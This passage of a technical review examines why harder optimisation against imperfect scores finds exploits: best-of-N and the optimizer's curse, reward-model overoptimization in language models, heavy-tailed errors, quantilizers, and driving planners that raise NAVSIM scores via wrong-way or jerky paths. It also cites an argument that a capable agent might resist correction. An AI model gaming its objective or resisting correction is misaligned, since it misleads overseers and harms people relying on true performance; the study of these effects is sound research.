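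Overman and Bayati note that the controller must observe the harm after each action, although it tolerates some noise and delay. It controls the long-run rate of violations, so it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

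## Why searching more plans finds more bad ones

How soon a harder search finds a loophole in the cost function, and whether it does more good than harm before then, depends on how large and common the errors in the stated cost are. Best-of-N is the easiest search to analyse. It draws N candidate plans at random, computes each one's stated cost and carries out the plan with the lowest. CEM and MPPI are more elaborate, but they also draw samples and favour those with low stated costs.

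### When the errors are ordinary noise

Suppose the true values of plans (the negatives of their costs) follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The planner estimates each value with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The estimates have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning plan looks 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 better than average. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so the plan is actually only half that much better, or 1.77.

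| Candidates | Estimated value of the winner | True value of the winner | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

More search still helps here, but it also disappoints more. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, gave the effect its name. It doesn't require any bias in the individual estimates. The bias comes from choosing, because a plan with a lucky error is more likely to win. Their simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest one averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets nothing. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. (Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) replaced some faulty simulation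 results, but this pattern survived.)

They propose pulling each estimate towards the average before comparing them, and pulling noisier estimates further. In the table, this halves every estimate. The ranking stays the same, so the planner picks the same plan but no longer overestimates how well it will perform.

The adjustment can change which plan the planner chooses when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose plan A has an estimated value of 3 with an error variance of 1, and plan B has an estimated value of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The adjusted values are 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 and 2.5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2, so the planner switches to B. This would defend well against exploits if designers knew how unreliable the cost function was for each plan, but they are least likely to know that for strange plans.

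### When a few plans are exploits

Now suppose that 99% of plans are ordinary. Their stated cost equals their true cost, which averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are exploits, with a stated cost of 2 and a true cost of 50. An ordinary plan almost never costs less than 2, so the planner picks an exploit whenever the pool contains one. The chance that a pool of N plans contains at least one exploit is 1 − 0.99^N.

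| Candidates | Chance of an exploit in the pool | Average stated cost | Average true cost | Average true cost if exploits are 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.8 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.0 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.0 | 50.0 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | almost certain | 2.0 | 50.0 | 33.9 |

As the planner searches more candidates, the stated cost keeps falling until it reaches 2, so it can't be used to detect when the true cost starts to rise. If 1 in 100 candidates is an exploit, the average true cost is lowest at N = 2. If 1 in 10,000 is an exploit, the true cost falls until about a hundred candidates and then becomes much higher.

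Small tests can easily miss this. At N = 10, about 90% of runs find no exploit, and their true cost averages 8.5, clearly better than an unselected plan's. An engineer who runs five such tests has a 61% chance of seeing no exploits. If she then raises N to 1,000, nearly every run finds one.

Real planners draw far more samples than that. The racing car's planner scored 1,200 trajectories 40 times a second, so even if only one in a million were an exploit, the planner would sample about three in a minute of driving. This estimate treats the samples as independent, but MPPI draws them around its current plan. CEM can also make a rare exploit common. If one of its ten elites is an exploit, that exploit makes up a tenth of the data CEM uses to fit the next round's distribution.

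### The curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall in models from the GPT-3 series, which are very weak by today's standards. They needed true scores for a huge number of answers. Collecting these from people would have been too expensive, so they used a scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its ratings the gold score. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. For each prompt, they drew n answers and kept the one that the smaller scorer rated highest.

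The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues found that it fits

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selection shifts the answers from what the model would normally write. α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the scorer's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

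With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.00 near n = 150 and drops to 0.66 at n = 60,000. It reaches zero only at about 24 million answers, because d grows very slowly with n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, since more search always helps in the bell-curve example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep giving them higher scores even at lengths where they are no longer better.

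Larger scorers and more training data gave higher gold scores. Increasing the model that wrote the answers from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, by contrast, larger networks found the ramp-blocking exploit. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and neither model was searching for exploits on its own.

More training data seems to help only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 8,192 answers per prompt and scorers trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain in gold score rose linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

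The problem also occurs in methods that train a model on preferences without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

All the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from another model, so they don't measure any gap between what human raters would choose and what people want. The experiments also used text, but researchers have since taken similar measurements on robot planners.

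### Heavy-tailed errors

Exploits needn't form a separate group. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a smooth distribution of errors can make selection useless if its tail is heavy. An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

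Suppose a plan has a score of 10, which is the sum of its true value and an independent error. If both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most likely split is 5 and 5. The probability of a split is proportional to exp(−value²/2 − error²/2), which is exp(−25) for an even split and exp(−50) if the whole score is error. So a very high score here is good evidence of a good plan.

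But suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. An error above 10 then happens once in 1,000 plans, while a true value above 10 happens about once in 10²³. Nearly every plan that scores above 10 is therefore a mediocre plan with a huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of plans that score above a threshold falls back to the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, that average instead grows without limit.

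Heavy tails also make a common remedy, penalising KL divergence from familiar behaviour, less effective. With the 1/x³ errors, about one plan in a billion has an error above 1,000. A planner that picks such plans 1% of the time raises its average score by more than 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 for best-of-2, and the true value barely changes.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open scorers for language models and found mostly light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but samples of 16,000 to 30,000 responses provide little evidence about errors that occur once in a million. A separate search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

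Kwa and colleagues think the scorers' errors probably depend on quality, which breaks the assumption of independence. This could explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even if scorers have light tails. In the example with 1% exploits, only the terrible plans have errors, so the errors depend completely on quality.

A milder dependence can also spoil the result. In one of their examples, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad plans but noisy for plans within one standard deviation of average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to the middling plans, simply because those are the only ones that can get lucky. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the true value as the average, but with their numbers it seems to be one standard deviation above. Either way, harder selection stops helping.)

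### When best-of-N is sound

Designers can use best-of-N safely if good plans are much more common than exploits. If 1 in 10,000 sampled plans is an exploit, a pool of 100 usually contains a good plan and no exploit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise using coverage, which measures how often the sampler produces the plans that a good planner would choose. A larger coverage coefficient C means worse coverage. For example, C is 100 if a good planner would always choose from a set that makes up 1% of the samples.

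They prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than

¼ × √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the sampler's plans. With 1% exploits, the error is 48 on one plan in 100 and zero on the rest, so ε² is about 23. For C = 100, the formula gives 12. In other words, for any method there is some problem with this coverage and this average error on which the method does at least 12 points worse than a good planner. The typical error, √23 or 4.8, looks much less alarming than that. But an average over all plans can hide an error ten times as large in the 1% that the search is looking for.

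Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can match the best possible guarantee if N is chosen well and every plan that a good planner would choose is common enough among the samples. Past a critical N, its performance declines. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can increase a plan's chance of selection, using the same χ² measure as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall. With the new method, designers choose a penalty strength instead of N. This is probably an improvement, because they can then add computing power without making the selection favour high scores more strongly.

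### Quantilizers

A simpler way to limit selection is to accept plans other than the best one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the plans from a starting distribution by their stated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The starting distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the proposal, and Taylor presented it at a workshop in 2016.

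The main guarantee is that, on average, a quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much hidden harm as the starting distribution. The proof is short:

1. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the starting distribution.
2. The best fraction has a total probability of q, so picking at random within it means dividing each plan's probability by q. A plan inside it has probability D(a)/q, and a plan outside it has probability zero. (A plan on the boundary falls somewhere between.)
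3. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
4. The average harm adds up each plan's probability times its harm. If no harm is negative, the total can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q.

In the example with 1% exploits, each exploit has a hidden harm of 50 − 2 = 48, so the average hidden harm in the starting distribution is 0.48. With q = 0.1, all the exploits land in the best tenth, where they make up 10% of the plans. The average hidden harm there is 10% of 48, or 4.8, exactly ten times the starting value. The example therefore reaches the bound, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions.

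| Fraction q | Share of exploits in it | Average true cost | Average true cost if exploits are 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1% | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 50.0 | 7.8 |

Best-of-N has a similar bound, because a plan can't be chosen unless it is drawn, and N draws make that at most N times as likely as a single draw. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 both give an average true cost of 12.4 here. With enough computing power to draw 1,000 plans, taking the best one gives a true cost of about 50, while picking at random from the best 500 gives about 10. Taylor also proved that, for a given limit on how much more likely any plan can become, quantilizing gets the highest stated value.

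### What the 1/q bound depends on

The bound depends on the starting distribution. If 5% of plans were exploits, the initial hidden harm would be 2.4, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it to 24. If the household robot drew its candidates from recordings of people steering it, dragging the rug would be very rare, and a quantilizer would keep it fairly rare. If it drew random wheel commands instead, nobody knows how many of them would drag the rug. Designers could choose a very conservative distribution, but it would contain few plans better than what people already do.

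MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in each action's probability multiply over a sequence of actions. Suppose an exploit needs three unusual actions in a row, each with a 1% chance under the starting distribution. The whole sequence then has a one in a million chance. A quantilizer that picks each action separately with q = 0.1 can raise each action's chance to 10%, which raises the sequence's chance to one in 1,000. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this within a single plan, but most robots replan many times a second, so the increases can still multiply from one plan to the next.

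The guarantee also assumes that the stated value is wrong mainly in one direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when plans can be much worse than they look but not much better. If there's a limit to how much worse they can be but not to how much better, either imitating the demonstrations or choosing the plan with the highest stated value gives a better guarantee. If there's no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. This is because large hidden benefits can cancel out large hidden harms in the starting distribution, and a quantilizer may discard the benefits but keep the harms.

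Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward. Policies trained fully on the flawed rewards did badly on the true ones; the hopper, for example, leaned over and fell. The quantilizers beat these policies on all three tasks. With q = 0.01, the hopper also did much better than with plain imitation, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a car between hills and a pinball game. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal quantilizer in the proof.

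*When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same theory, notes that adding a penalty for unusual actions doesn't give the same protection. A planner that maximises stated value minus such a penalty tends to settle on one action. If that action has an enormous hidden cost, the planner incurs it every time, whereas a quantilizer spreads its choices across different actions.

### The case for limiting optimisation

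Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation as a matter of principle. They start from the claim that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its stated objective, because models, data and computing power are finite. They add that the stated objective never fully captures what the developers want.

The effect of more optimisation depends on whether the combined gap or the true goal has the heavier tail. If the goal's tail is heavier, more optimisation keeps helping. As the gap's tail gets heavier, more optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the loss has no limit. Since developers can't write down the true goal, they can't measure the gap's tail, so they can't tell in advance where the harm begins. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop early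 enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent. They add that a capable agent might resist correction once its behaviour diverges from what people want, which would make the effects of optimising too far hard to reverse.

The examples above support the first part of this. Best-of-100 is a good choice when exploits are 1 in 10,000 and a terrible one when they are 1 in 100, and a few small runs may not distinguish the two cases. But not knowing how common exploits are also makes it hard to say where the limit should be. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a plausible default, not a proven one, and acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Gao and colleagues could also predict the decline at high n from smaller experiments, although they had gold scores and a smooth curve to extend.

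If people can check plans by their true cost, they can calculate how many they need to check for a given search. If they check m random plans and find no exploit, they can be about 95% confident that exploits make up less than 3/m of the total. Finding no exploits in 300 plans therefore shows only that the exploit rate is probably below about 1%. For a search of 1,000 candidates to have less than a 1% chance of turning up an exploit, the rate has to be below about 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean plans to establish. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 needs a rate below 1 in 1,000 for the same assurance, which takes about 3,000 clean plans, however many candidates it draws.

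## Driving planners that search for a high benchmark score

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of driving plans by hand, so researchers score them automatically on benchmarks such as NAVSIM (*NAVSIM*, 2024). Researchers first used the NAVSIM score to compare planners, but some now train planners on it or search for plans that maximise it, which makes the score the planner's stated objective.

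In this field, a planner is usually a neural network that turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds. Some of these networks compare many candidate paths. Others output only one, which makes them closer to trained policies.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM takes a four-second path, and a tracking controller steers a simulated car along it. Other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car. The score, where higher is better, is

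no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term is between 0 and 1. The first two multiply a weighted average of the other three, whose weights are 5, 5 and 2. Leaving the road or causing a collision with another road user therefore reduces the whole score to zero, and hitting a stationary object at least halves it.

In NAVSIM, a plan that passes every check and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12 = 0.917. The same plan would score 0.75 if it failed the comfort check and 0 if it left the road. It would still score 0.917 if it covered the same distance in the oncoming lane without hitting anything, because NAVSIM measures driving direction but, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes, gives it a weight of zero.

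The gates fix one fault of the older driving rewards, because a crash can no longer score higher than staying parked. A car that makes no progress but passes everything else scores 7/12, or 0.583. But a planner that drove perfectly in seven of twelve scenes and crashed in the other five would get the same average. The score can rank planners, but it shouldn't be used to decide how many crashes are acceptable.

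### Driving the wrong way for free

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested the missing direction term directly. They took paths along the middle of the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speeds. They kept only pairs in which the original and shifted paths both passed the gates, had the same time-to-collision and comfort results, and made nearly the same progress.

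This left 42 pairs. The wrong-way paths travelled 8.80 metres against the traffic on average, but the two groups' mean scores differed by only 0.000019. When Zhu and colleagues made driving direction a gate, the wrong-way paths scored 0.797 lower on average.

The pairs prove that the score permits wrong-way driving, but they don't show that optimisation leads to it. To test whether it does, Zhu and colleagues compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. Each planner first learned to imitate human driving, then trained on the NAVSIM score or, for Qwen-Drive, a variant that also rewarded staying near the human driver's path.

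| Planner | NAVSIM score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

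Heading jitter adds up how abruptly the planned path changes its rate of turning, so it is zero for a straight line or a steady curve. ReCogDrive-2B's heading jitter rose from about 29 degrees to 97. Its driving-direction score fell much less, and Qwen-Drive's score fell too little to distinguish from chance.

NoRD is the counterexample, because its score rose the most and its direction, lane keeping and jitter all improved. The share of its plans that passed both gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while its average progress on passing plans hardly changed, so it became safer without driving faster. NoRD started with a lower score and could still improve by staying on the road, so it may not have reached the stage in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model where further gains worsen the attributes that the objective leaves out. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving,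 which may have helped, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test that.

### Thresholds and the tracking controller

Even a term that is in the formula can fail to influence the plan. NAVSIM's comfort term sets limits on acceleration, turning and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), and a plan passes if it stays within all of them. The braking limit is 4.05 metres per second squared, so braking at 4 scores the same as braking at 0.5. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, only 0.14% of plans failed, so nearly every plan got the two points for comfort.

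These thresholds lead to ties. DiffusionDrive v2, another planner trained by reinforcement learning, generated 800 candidates per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest score, and the average tie included about 147 candidates. Heading jitter among the tied plans ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, but the smoother plans scored no higher.

Some of this insensitivity is harmless. The average peak forward jerk of Plan-R1, a planner tested on a different benchmark, rose from 0.77 to 0.90 metres per second cubed after reinforcement learning. NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13, so passengers probably wouldn't mind the increase. A threshold is a reasonable penalty if people don't care about differences below it.

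The tracking controller hides other differences, because NAVSIM scores the simulated car's movement instead of the planned path. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's paths, which removed at least 70% of the heading jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

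A more detailed comfort term wouldn't necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail check with three graded versions, and DiffusionDrive v2 still outscored its less jittery predecessor under each. The graded terms still measured the movement after the controller had smoothed it.

### Gains that reverse when the car replans

Real cars also have tracking controllers, so planning a rough path isn't a problem if the controller reliably smooths it. NAVSIM can't test whether the gains depend on that smoothing, because the planner plans only once per scene.

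Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a closed-loop test, in which the planner makes a new plan every half-second from the car's latest position. They used 288 four-second scenes, selected because another planner had failed in similar tests. In one condition, the usual controller tracked each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. The table shows the average scores before and after reinforcement learning.

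| Planner | Tracking controller | Playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Under playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before reinforcement learning and 111 after it. An earlier playback run suggests how this happened. In about 83% of the trained planner's plans, the car was due to slow down during the second half-second. But the car carried out only the first half-second of each plan, and the next plan usually set a higher speed for the same moment than the previous one had. In 196 of 287 scenes, the planned speed was raised in this way at all seven updates. In one of those scenes, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second and left the road. NAVSIM would have scored each plan as if the car were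 going to slow down.

When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, switching between the controller and playback hardly changed the trained planner's score. The problem therefore seems to come from replanning. They suspect the controller suppresses variations that playback lets through, but they haven't isolated the cause.

Playback is also less realistic, since no real car follows a path perfectly. Reinforcement learning helped all four planners when they ran with the controller. The reversal is therefore better evidence that the gains depend on the controller than that these planners would drive worse on a road.

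### Searching at run time with TOAD

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents TOAD, a method that searches for a better path while the car is driving and leaves the planner's network unchanged. A car on the road can't compute its NAVSIM score, which depends on what other vehicles do next, so TOAD uses a scorer trained to predict the score from the camera images and the proposed path. The search therefore optimises a prediction of a score that is itself a stand-in for good driving.

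TOAD is a version of CEM:

1. An existing planner proposes one or more paths and selects one. TOAD converts them into sequences of accelerations and turning rates.
2. It samples 64 variations on the selected path. How widely they vary depends on how much the planner's own proposals differ.
3. It rates each variation by its predicted score, minus a comfort penalty and an anchoring penalty for departing from the selected path.
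4. It keeps the best eight, samples again around them and repeats, usually for five rounds.
5. It compares the average of the final eight with the original path and returns whichever rates higher, this time without the anchoring penalty.

The anchoring penalty is 0.5 times the sum of the squared changes to the controls. Changing the acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared at each of eight steps adds 0.04 to the penalty, and changing it by 0.2 adds 0.16. Small corrections therefore incur a small penalty, but a very different path is chosen only if its predicted score is much higher. The penalty is meant to keep the search where the scorer is reliable, much as Laidlaw and colleagues penalised a policy for leaving familiar states. Removing it lowered the benchmark score by 4.5 points out of 100 for the DrivoR planner and 4.1 for iPad.

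With iPad, the official score peaked after five rounds of search and then declined, even though the search was still optimising the predicted score. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the scorer's imperfect match with the official score. For example, the scorer doesn't predict whether consecutive plans will be consistent with each other.

That experiment used the second version of the NAVSIM score, which includes driving direction. Zhu and colleagues ran TOAD's search with DrivoR against the first version of the score. After one round, the candidate with the highest predicted score had gained 0.008 on the official score, but its driving-direction score had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. After ten rounds, that candidate's driving-direction score was 0.906, compared with 0.931 for the path TOAD would have driven, so TOAD's safeguards prevented part of the decline.

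### The scorer matters more than the search

Xu and colleagues also tried the search with a scorer from another planner, GTRS-A, which had learned to rate a fixed set of paths. These are scores out of 100 on the second version:

| Method | iPad | DrivoR |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 34.7 | 54.6 |
| GTRS-A's scorer ranks the planner's own candidates | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| TOAD searches with GTRS-A's scorer | 23.9 | 24.7 |
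| TOAD searches with DrivoR's scorer | 49.8 | 56.3 |

GTRS-A's scorer did little harm when it ranked iPad's existing paths, but searching with it cut the benchmark score by almost a third. Testing it only by ranking iPad's paths would not have revealed the problem. DrivoR's scorer was trained to rate freely generated paths, which is probably why it worked better on the new paths that the search found.

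Xu and colleagues limited the damage from a weak scorer by stopping the search when that scorer's confidence dropped and requiring any change to also pass the original planner's scorer. With GTRS-A's scorer, these safeguards raised DrivoR's result from 24.7 to 54.2, still slightly below its result before the search.

Strong evidence supports search when the scorer is good. TOAD improved all seven planners that Xu and colleagues tested, and iPad's gain came mainly from fewer collisions and road departures. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, TOAD raised DrivoR's score from 39.7 to 49.9 on one of the four datasets, with smaller gains on two and a small loss on the fourth. In Zhu and colleagues' closed-loop test, TOAD gained 0.073 with the tracking controller and 0.093 under playback, so its benefit did not depend on the controller.

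The averages hide some losses. TOAD lowered the score in 18% to 35% of scenes, depending on the planner and benchmark version. Most of these losses were slight reductions in progress, but on the benchmark's second version, 5% to 17% of scenes lost more than 10 points.

### More candidates, worse choices

A larger search can fail because it finds no better path or because it finds one but the scorer ranks a worse path above it. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated these problems by adding 960 candidates to the top 64 from each of six planners. The extra candidates improved the best available path by 0.22 to 1.47 points out of 100, but they also gave a single scorer more chances to choose badly, and the path it selected got worse by 1.49 to 1.89 points.

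The official score can also change sharply. In one scene, moving the requested endpoint five centimetres to the side changed the score from 100 to 0. A scorer that is accurate on average can easily miss a boundary that narrow.

Requiring two scorers to agree made the larger search safer but not much more useful. Joint selection from the larger pool scored 1.45 to 2.34 points higher than selection by one scorer when Rao and colleagues let both methods change the same number of plans. But adding the extra 960 candidates to the original 64 changed the joint-selection score by between −0.17 and +0.36 points.

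The full method, DriveTTO, builds new paths in several stages and uses two scorers to check many of the changes. Across 12,146 scenes, it raised the average score from 94.88 to 95.51. It repaired about 102 of the 198 plans that had scored zero, but caused 41 others to score zero. In 118 scenes, the score dropped by more than 20 points. Requiring both scorers to prefer the final path to the original reduced these large drops from 118 to 21, but also reduced the repairs from about 102 to about 11.

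Rao and colleagues chose their settings using scenes from the evaluation, so these gains need confirmation on new recordings. DriveTTO also took a median of 1.31 seconds per scene, which is too slow for a car that replans every half-second.

Agreement between scorers protects against errors they don't share. If both predict a score that ignores driving direction, they can agree on a path in the oncoming lane. DriveTTO partly avoids this by rejecting some changes that would lower its separate prediction of direction compliance.

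### Adding the missing term

NAVSIM's second version adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights. It keeps the weights of 5 for progress and time to collision, and replaces the old comfort term with lane keeping and two new comfort checks, each with a weight of 2. It also excuses a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

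The new terms also have thresholds. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the direction gate is 1 if the car covers less than 2 metres of an oncoming lane, outside junctions, within a second, 0.5 if it covers from 2 to 6 metres, and 0 if it covers 6 metres or more. A car driving along the oncoming lane at 1.5 metres per second would therefore score 1, though it would probably lose points for lane keeping.

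Zhu and colleagues rescored the existing plans with the new formula. ReCogDrive-2B's gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDrive v2's lead over its predecessor shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the official test for the second version, which requires new plans in both original and synthetic scenes, the two ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive showed no clear gain. NoRD still improved from 0.178 to 0.257.

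One of the new comfort checks compares consecutive plans. On the original scenes, ReCogDrive-2B's result on it fell from 0.764 to 0.329 after reinforcement learning. The new score therefore detects some behaviour the old one missed. But these planners had trained on the old score or something close to it, so the results don't show how training on the new one would affect them.

TOAD offers a more direct test, because its released objective for the second version includes driving direction. Adding that term seems to have worked for direction, whose average no longer declined under search but rose slightly, by 0.0011 on the original scenes (to 0.9944) and by 0.0019 on the synthetic ones (to 0.9388).

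The same objective has no term for lane keeping, although the official score does. In Xu and colleagues' results, search lowered the lane-keeping score on the original scenes for all six planners, from 95.8 to 89.1 in the worst case. On the synthetic scenes, the lane-keeping score rose for four planners and fell for two, so search doesn't always lower it. The official scores still rose for all six planners, because the gains on other terms were larger and lane keeping makes up only two of the sixteen points in the weighted average.

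## Robot planners that search against learned human preferences

NAVSIM's designers could write a formula for good driving, though an incomplete one. For many robot tasks, it is easier for people to judge which of two attempts was better than to write a formula. An algorithm can learn a cost function from these judgments, and a planner can then search for plans that minimise it.

### Learning a cost from comparisons

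The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people tend to prefer the plan with the lower cost but choose less consistently when the costs are close:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(cost(A) − cost(B)))

If plan A's cost is 2 lower than plan B's, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time, compared with 50% if the costs are equal. The algorithm adjusts the cost function until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The predictions depend only on differences in cost, so adding 100 to every plan's cost doesn't change them.

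Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* to learn the objective of a model predictive controller. The controller had to bring three simulated masses, joined by springs, to rest. A formula supplied the preferences in place of a human. In the harder of two tests, it ranked runs that settled sooner higher and broke ties in favour of smaller forces.

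| Labelled pairs | Choices predicted correctly | Median steps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 83.2% | 10 |
| 20 | 90.6% | 16 |
| 100 | 93.6% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 8 |

With 20 pairs, the learned cost predicted choices better than random weights did but produced a slower controller. With 100 or more pairs, it produced a faster one.

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, reduced the number of labels needed by choosing which pairs of runs to compare. One method picks recorded pairs that differ from earlier ones and for which the current cost function gives either run a nearly 50% chance of being preferred. Another compares a new run by the learned controller with a run by a different controller, often an older version. With 40 labelled pairs, each method did about as well as a controller trained on 300.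 The count of 40 slightly understates the human input needed, because in each round they trained two candidate cost functions and kept the one with the better settling times, a choice that a person would have to make in practice. The preferences were again simulated.

### Testing the planner against a perfect scorer

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, a preprint, measured how harder search against a learned scorer affects the true result. They used two simulated walkers, the half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper, and a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. Each task comes with a true reward, so they could also run the planner with a perfect scorer. (They work with rewards, so higher scores are better.)

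At each step, the planner, MPPI, takes the plan of a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and adds random noise to make 256 proposals of 20 steps each. It then takes a weighted average of the proposals. A temperature of 3 gives a gentle search, and 0.01 gives a hard search that puts nearly all the weight on the best proposal. The main experiments use the simulator itself to predict outcomes, so wrong predictions can't explain the failures.

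The scorer is a small neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry model. For the walkers, it learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, which agreed with the true ranking 73% of the time for the half-cheetah and 64% for the hopper. For the arm, most labels came from a simulated labeller that was right on 86% to 88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs, watching two clips side by side without knowing the true scores. They could answer "can't tell", which trained the scorer to predict 50% for that pair.

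The table gives the average true return, which is the total true reward over an episode. For the arm, it also gives the number of successful runs.

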